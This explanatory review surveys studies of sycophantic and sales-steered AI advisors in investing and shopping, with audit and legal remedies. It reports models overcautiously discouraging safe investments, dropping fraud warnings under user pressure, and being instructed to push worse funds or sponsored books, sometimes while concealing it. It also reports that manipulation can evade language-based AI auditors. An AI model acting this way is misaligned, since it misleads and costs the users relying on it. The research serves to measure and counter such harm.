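Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested whether sycophancy makes chatbots dangerous to people who are excited about a scam. The preregistered experiment used seven models and twelve investments. Three were safe, three were risky but legitimate, and six were frauds or had implausible returns, such as 40% a year with no volatility. In half of the 3,360 conversations the investor asked neutrally for an assessment, and in the other half they were already enthusiastic. The investor then pushed back against any warning. Separately, 1,201 US adults played the advisor for the same investments.

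None of the models endorsed a fraud in the first reply. The human advisors endorsed one 13% of the time when the investor was neutral and 14% when the investor was eager. The models' warnings were, if anything, slightly stronger for eager investors (4.64 against 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 5). Under later pressure, the models switched from a warning to an endorsement in fewer than 3 replies in 1,000.

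The human failures have little to do with flattery, since eagerness barely affected them. These people mostly failed to recognise the fraud. They were members of the public, so the comparison doesn't show how a licensed advisor would do.

The models' perfect score on fraud is partly due to general caution. They endorsed the safe investments, such as an index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisors. An advisor that warned against everything would never endorse a fraud, but it would also discourage people from investing in good funds.

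Some models weakened their warnings under pressure. GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by an average of 2.3 points after one round of pressure, and in one conversation it replaced its warning with a checklist for going ahead. An instruction to maximise user satisfaction also softened the warnings by 0.44 points, although every reply still contained one. Companies have since replaced most of the tested models, so the finding that models differed matters more than how any particular model scored.

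### Frauds, facts and matters of degree

The two experiments' results are easier to reconcile because they measured different things. Powdthavee scored the advice without observing any investor's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann observed decisions, and their chatbot's slant came mainly from which considerations it raised. An investment promising an impossible return leaves little room for that kind of selection, and Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to agree when the danger is obvious.

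Most financial questions are less clear than cases of fraud. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The chatbot objects, the user replies that they have done their research, and the chatbot moves on to comparing loan rates. A few people might sensibly take this risk, but the user has supplied no new fact about it, so the chatbot had no reason to drop its objection. The same could happen with a savings rate of 3% or a portfolio with 90% in one company, since the chatbot can always find something true to say in favour of either.

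An advisor can still give in to the user when a question has a right answer. In Naveed and Fain's study, simulated users repeatedly disputed GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions that people often get wrong. The model ended with the right answer 60% of the time with no special instructions, and 82% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found only low to modest losses of accuracy when users disputed correct answers in financial tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between tasks with and without a correct answer. There is therefore still little evidence for a sharp distinction between facts and matters of degree. Users may instead be protected when an error is both obvious and dangerous, which is rare in everyday advice.

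The strongest evidence of harm comes from personal conflicts, where there is seldom a clear right answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who got AI replies that affirmed their behavior became surer that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who got replies that did not. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments compare two kinds of AI, so they don't show whether people would have done better with no AI.

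### Why satisfied users are poor evidence

Companies often compare chatbots by user ratings. Naveed and Fain show how this could go wrong. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, two sycophantic ones, and one instructed to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. The last version had kept the most correct answers under pressure, but people found it the least respectful and least satisfying. Its average satisfaction score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary version.

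In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve their emails. Another AI model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably between versions. Satisfaction with a version in the discussions therefore did not predict how much it would help people write better. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the advisor disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a company could make an honest advisor more popular by changing its tone, without making it less honest.

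Users don't want unlimited agreement either. Neither sycophantic version got better ratings than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Ordinary chatbots may already agree about as much as people like. All 102 other models Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has shown no upward trend since 2024.

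People given a direct choice still tend to pick the agreeable advisor. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In the charity experiment, people who thought their advisor agreed with them thought it was less manipulative.

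Users may give lower ratings once a mistake has consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up ratings of real conversations and found above-average ratings for those that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions. Ratings were well below average when users had already acted on a distorted judgment, but stayed above average when users had only adopted a false belief. A pension saver might hold such a belief for decades before learning how much money it cost them.

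## When the advisor is built to sell

Sycophancy pulls advice towards what the user already thinks. A company can also instruct an advisor to steer users towards whatever earns the company the most, and chatbot companies have a growing commercial interest in doing so. Google shows ads in its AI Overviews, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), revenue from the ChatGPT ads reportedly reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. Ads alone don't show that the advice is biased, but the paper also describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, given only a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice as much.

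No customers took part in that test. To learn whether people follow such advice and end up worse off, an experimenter needs a choice that has a right answer but doesn't appear to have one.

### A fund that is worse in every outcome

Greubel and colleagues built a choice of this kind from two sorts of fee. Suppose fund A takes $1 out of each payment and 4% of the final balance, while fund B takes $4 and 1%. Both track the same stock index. If the market doesn't move, a single payment leaves the investor with:

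| Payment | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $47.04 | $45.54 |
| $100 | $95.04 | $95.04 |
| $200 | $191.04 | $194.04 |

If the market doubles, every figure in the table doubles, and if it halves, every figure halves. The better fund is therefore the same whatever happens. Anyone who pays in less than $100 at a time should choose A, and anyone who pays in more should choose B. In general, a payment of $x$ into a fund with a purchase fee of $\beta$ and a final fee of $\alpha$ leaves

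$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\times \text{market growth}$$

and the two funds are equally good when

$$x = \frac{\beta_B(1-\alpha_B)-\beta_A(1-\alpha_A)}{\alpha_A-\alpha_B} = \frac{3.96-0.96}{0.03} = 100$$

In the experiment, fund A charged 2 units plus 9% and fund B charged 6 units plus 3%, so fund A was better for payments below about 67 units and fund B for larger ones. Investors received 100 units in each of six periods and decided how much to invest, from 15 units to all 100, before they saw the exact fees and chose a fund. Advice could therefore affect which fund they chose but not how much they invested, and by then one fund was the wrong choice for them however cautious they were.

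The experiment took place online in April and May 2026, with 2,300 people in the role of investor:

- 300 chose without advice.
- 600 talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.
- 600 talked to the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. They knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice.
- 600 talked to another participant who earned £2.50 if they chose a particular fund.
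- 200 talked, on the same terms, to someone who reported working as a financial advisor.

Each advisor, human or chatbot, had to promote a randomly chosen fund, so some investors heard a case for the fund that was better for them and others heard a case for the worse one.

### How far the advice moved people

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each kind of advisor:

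| Advisor | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The chatbot raised the rate of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference in either case.

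Ordinary participants moved people 9.9 points less than the bank's chatbot did when promoting the better fund, and 13.6 points less when promoting the worse one. Professionals came closer to the chatbot, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from its results when they promoted the worse fund, although the group was small and Greubel and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. Customers who avoid a bank's chatbot and talk to its commissioned staff instead may not be much safer.

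A company that always promotes the same product will sometimes be right. Suppose the product is the best choice for a share $q$ of its customers. Using the chatbot's results, the share of customers who choose correctly would be roughly

$$34.4 + 52.8\,q$$

This average is higher than the 63.7% who chose correctly alone only if $q$ is above about 0.56. If the product suits half the customers, the average is 60.8%, close to the result without advice, even though the chatbot helped many customers and harmed many others.

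The 63.7% also combines two groups of investors with very different results. B was better for those who paid in at least 67 units a period, and 87.7% of them chose it without advice. Only 28.1% of those who paid in less chose correctly. Most people in both groups chose B, perhaps because a low management fee is the familiar sign of a cheap fund.

When the chatbot promoted A, the share of correct choices rose from 28.1% to 74.4% among small investors but fell from 87.7% to 48.4% among large investors. Greubel and colleagues doubt, on this evidence, that financial literacy alone protects people from biased advice. Their doubt is reasonable, but the result supports it less strongly than it appears to, because many of the large investors may have had the right answer only because a familiar rule happened to fit. Someone who had actually compared the fees might have been harder to mislead.

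Given the index's expected growth, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor at most 9 pence on average, and almost nothing when the funds were almost equally good. Investors therefore had little reason to question the chatbot. The experiment shows how often advice led people to the wrong fund, but the cost of such mistakes depends on the product. In a pension that grows by 5% a year, an extra annual fee of half a percentage point reduces the final balance by about 13% after 30 years.

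### Why the chatbot was more effective

Greubel and colleagues searched the conversations for an explanation of the chatbots' advantage but did not find one. Investors sent chatbots and human advisors about the same number of messages, most often just one. Both kinds of advisor gave clear recommendations at similar rates and mostly talked about fees.

An AI model then rated how persuasive each advisor was from 1 to 9, without being told whether the advisor was human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the human advisors 4.73. Once the economists accounted for these ratings, the chatbots' advantage fell from 12.2 points to 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. But when they also accounted for differences in writing style, the advantage was 6.3 points.

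GPT-5 mini had given the advice and also did the rating, so it might have favoured its own way of writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, which makes it less likely that this bias explains the whole difference. But the ratings can't show what caused the difference. Investors knew whether they were talking to an AI, and some may have assumed that an AI would be better at comparing fees.

### Sponsored books and dearer clothes

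Shopping experiments have found similar effects with products people wanted for themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book if promotion had no effect.

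| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that displayed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

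The detection score is the average share of the books people suspected that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Shopping by chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the model to promote sponsored books produced a large increase. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly, though their makers have since released successors.

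Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That may be true, but the choice detects a loss only when someone is steered from a book they value at more than $1 to one they value at less. Someone steered from a book worth $5 to them to one worth $2 would keep either, and someone who valued both at less than $1 would take the cash in both cases. Asking for the highest price each person would pay, before and after the conversation, would have been more informative.

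When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have lost little, since each set of books the chatbot retrieved matched the reader's request, but the same degree of steering would matter more with a mortgage.

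Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 participants €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used an ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched, and the steering version raised average spending by more than a euro. Amazon's customer ratings for the purchases were no higher.

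Ratings are a crude measure of quality, because a more expensive shirt might fit better or last longer without earning more stars. The results for the ordinary chatbots still matter because nobody had told them to sell anything. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best sellers. People using AI spent more even though they reported less trust than the searchers did.

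### When the aim is to mislead

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the AI aims plainly against the user's interest. The 233 participants made decisions for a fictional person with stated needs and a budget. Those in the financial part of the study chose products such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. One option suited the person, while the others cost too much, tied the person to a subscription, or resembled a scam.

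People who talked to a manipulative version of GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim, moved to a harmful option in about 61% of the financial cases. The paper gives two figures for the neutral version, 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, both well below 61%. People switched to the best option in 32% of cases with the neutral version and 5% with the manipulative one. Giving the model a list of psychological tactics made no detectable difference to how often people moved to a harmful option.

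The choices were hypothetical and the model is old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what would happen with real money and a current chatbot, but the users' opinions are still informative. Of those who talked to the manipulative version in the financial part, 87% found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral version, and only 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, is the largest study of this kind. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, a choice between a stable and a risky fund, or a choice between two invented food supplements. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side. In one version it was instructed to use manipulative methods, and in another it was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A comparison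 group read cards that favoured one side.

The chatbot had the strongest effects in finance. Both versions changed people's minds about the funds more often than the cards did and made them more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice. The effects were weakest in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues caution that the health cards, which took the form of customer reviews, were unusually convincing. They conclude that results in one area don't reliably predict results in another, so a company can't use a test on supplements to show that its investment chatbot is safe.

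Neither fund was better for everyone, so the financial results measure influence and not harm.

### How steering escapes the usual measures

A seller's rule can leave a user's choices perfectly consistent, just as the rule of spending equal sums on each good can. If a chatbot teaches everyone to choose the fund with the lowest management fee, its users will pick fund B every time, and those making small payments will be worse off each time. They may also stand by the choice when someone challenges it, as did most of the readers who had kept their book.

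Ratings are a little more informative. In the fund experiment, investors rated the chatbot 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is clear when the two groups are compared, but a company that runs only a selling chatbot would see an average of 3.75 and have no reason to think anything was wrong.

A good result for a neutral chatbot doesn't carry over to one built to sell, even if both run on the same model. As a neutral advisor, GPT-5 mini picked the better fund 99% of the time. When Greubel and colleagues instructed it to promote the worse fund, only about a third of investors ended up with the better one. A bank could truthfully advertise the 99% figure while giving its customers the chatbot that promotes the worse fund. Evaluators therefore have to test the version that customers use, including the company's hidden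 instructions and list of products.

That test needs a benchmark the advisor can't influence, such as a dominated option as hard to spot as the worse fund, or prices people gave before receiving any advice.

Evaluators can also test for steering without knowing which product is best. They can change which product earns the commission and keep everything else the same, as the random draws in the fund and book experiments did. Suppose an insurer's chatbot recommends Plan A in 70% of conversations when A pays the commission and in 40% when B does. If the customers and plans are otherwise the same, the 30-point difference must come from the commission.

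This test doesn't measure how much anyone loses. It would also miss the extra spending that Zac and Gal found with ordinary chatbots, because there was no commission to move. To detect that spending, evaluators need a comparison group without a chatbot.

### Does disclosure help?

Disclosing the bank's conflict of interest to investors, the usual remedy, had no detectable effect in the fund experiment. The results don't rule out that it prevented up to about 9 points of the damage when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The bank told investors that a bonus depended on their choice but not which fund would trigger it, so they couldn't tell in which direction to correct the advice.

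The labels in the book experiment marked exactly which books were sponsored. With the labels and the warning, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the group with labels about two weeks later than the group without them, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Labels may help modestly, but they clearly didn't bring the share back down to the 27% seen when the chatbot merely displayed the sponsored books first.

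Telling people how accurate an advisor is seems to work better. In *The Role of AI Quality Disclosure in Lie Detection* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. A poor AI advisor made them less accurate than they would have been alone, but their accuracy recovered once they learned how poor it was. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) found in a simulated market that even partial information about the quality of AI systems could improve people's decisions.

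People can use an accuracy figure to decide how much weight to give the advice, but learning about a commission only alerts them that something might be wrong. A more useful disclosure for the bank's chatbot would be a test result, such as "35% of customers who used this chatbot chose the cheaper fund, compared with 64% of those who didn't". Nobody appears to have tested a disclosure like this for a chatbot built to sell, and the bank would have little reason to publish it voluntarily.

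### A second advisor

A customer could check a seller's recommendation with an independent chatbot. The 99% result suggests that a neutral model would usually catch the mistake in the fund experiment, provided the customer told it about the payment and both sets of fees. The result doesn't show what people would do when two advisors disagree. They might follow the one they heard first, or the one that sounded more confident.

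Schleef (2026) tested part of this idea in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, an experiment on whether consumers benefit from being able to choose among several algorithms. Schleef measured what people wanted, then gave them personalised recommendations. People chose options with a higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests. For the remedy to work, customers must also recognise which algorithm serves only their interests, but users who are being steered often think well of their advisor.

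A simpler option is to use the same chatbot but add a short request to the prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* tested requests that a non-technical user could add. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. The title refers to asking for a table, which makes it harder to leave out a cheaper alternative. The tests did not involve human users, and customers who don't suspect a problem have no reason to make the request. A seller could also write new instructions for the chatbot to get around it.

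### Audits

Audits don't rely on customers to notice steering. In a survey of 4,073 US adults, Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* found that 51% would trust a financial company's use of AI more if independent auditors examined its systems. More trust is desirable only if audits can find steering, and the evidence on whether they can depends on what the auditors look for.

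One approach is to search conversations for manipulative language. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model detected steering in their shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to look for eight kinds of manipulative language. The judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

Even a judge that detected manipulative language perfectly could miss much of the harm. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained manipulative language when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The two versions changed people's views about equally often, so an auditor who counted suspicious phrases would have scored the goal-only version much better than its effect on people deserved.

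Auditing the recommendations themselves is more promising. Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm shouldn't recommend a product that leaves the customer with less in every outcome than another with the same benefits, unless it records a reason specific to that customer. They also suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a human review. The first rule would catch the worse fund but not a health plan that costs $1,000 more and covers one extra hospital, because a few customers might want that hospital. Moving the commission between plans would show whether the chatbot recommends that plan because of the hospital or the commission.

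### Duties to the customer

Existing law restricts some selling by chatbot, and Greubel and colleagues summarise the main rules. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has generally required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require them to say whose interests the AI serves. The Act also bans manipulative AI, but only when strict conditions are met, including significant harm.

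EU investment law goes further. A chatbot that uses a client's circumstances to recommend a particular fund generally counts as giving investment advice. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, check that the fund is suitable and consider equivalent products. A chatbot that recommends only a provider may fall outside these rules. The law also forbids pay schemes that encourage staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. The economists want regulators to make clear that a similar limit applies to a chatbot's instructions.

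In the United States, the rules depend on what kind of firm gives the advice. Registered investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. Brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which they can't satisfy just by disclosing a conflict. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in the customer's best interest. Consumer Reports notes that general laws against unfair and deceptive practices apply to other AI-driven financial services, although legislators didn't write them with such systems in mind.

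Zac and Gal think lawmakers should seriously consider extending fiduciary-like duties to AI shopping advisors. Such a duty addresses the cause of the problem, the instruction to sell, and doesn't rely on customers to protect themselves. But no one seems to have studied whether it changes what AI advisors recommend. Regulators could find out by requiring firms to run the commission test before and after a new rule takes effect.
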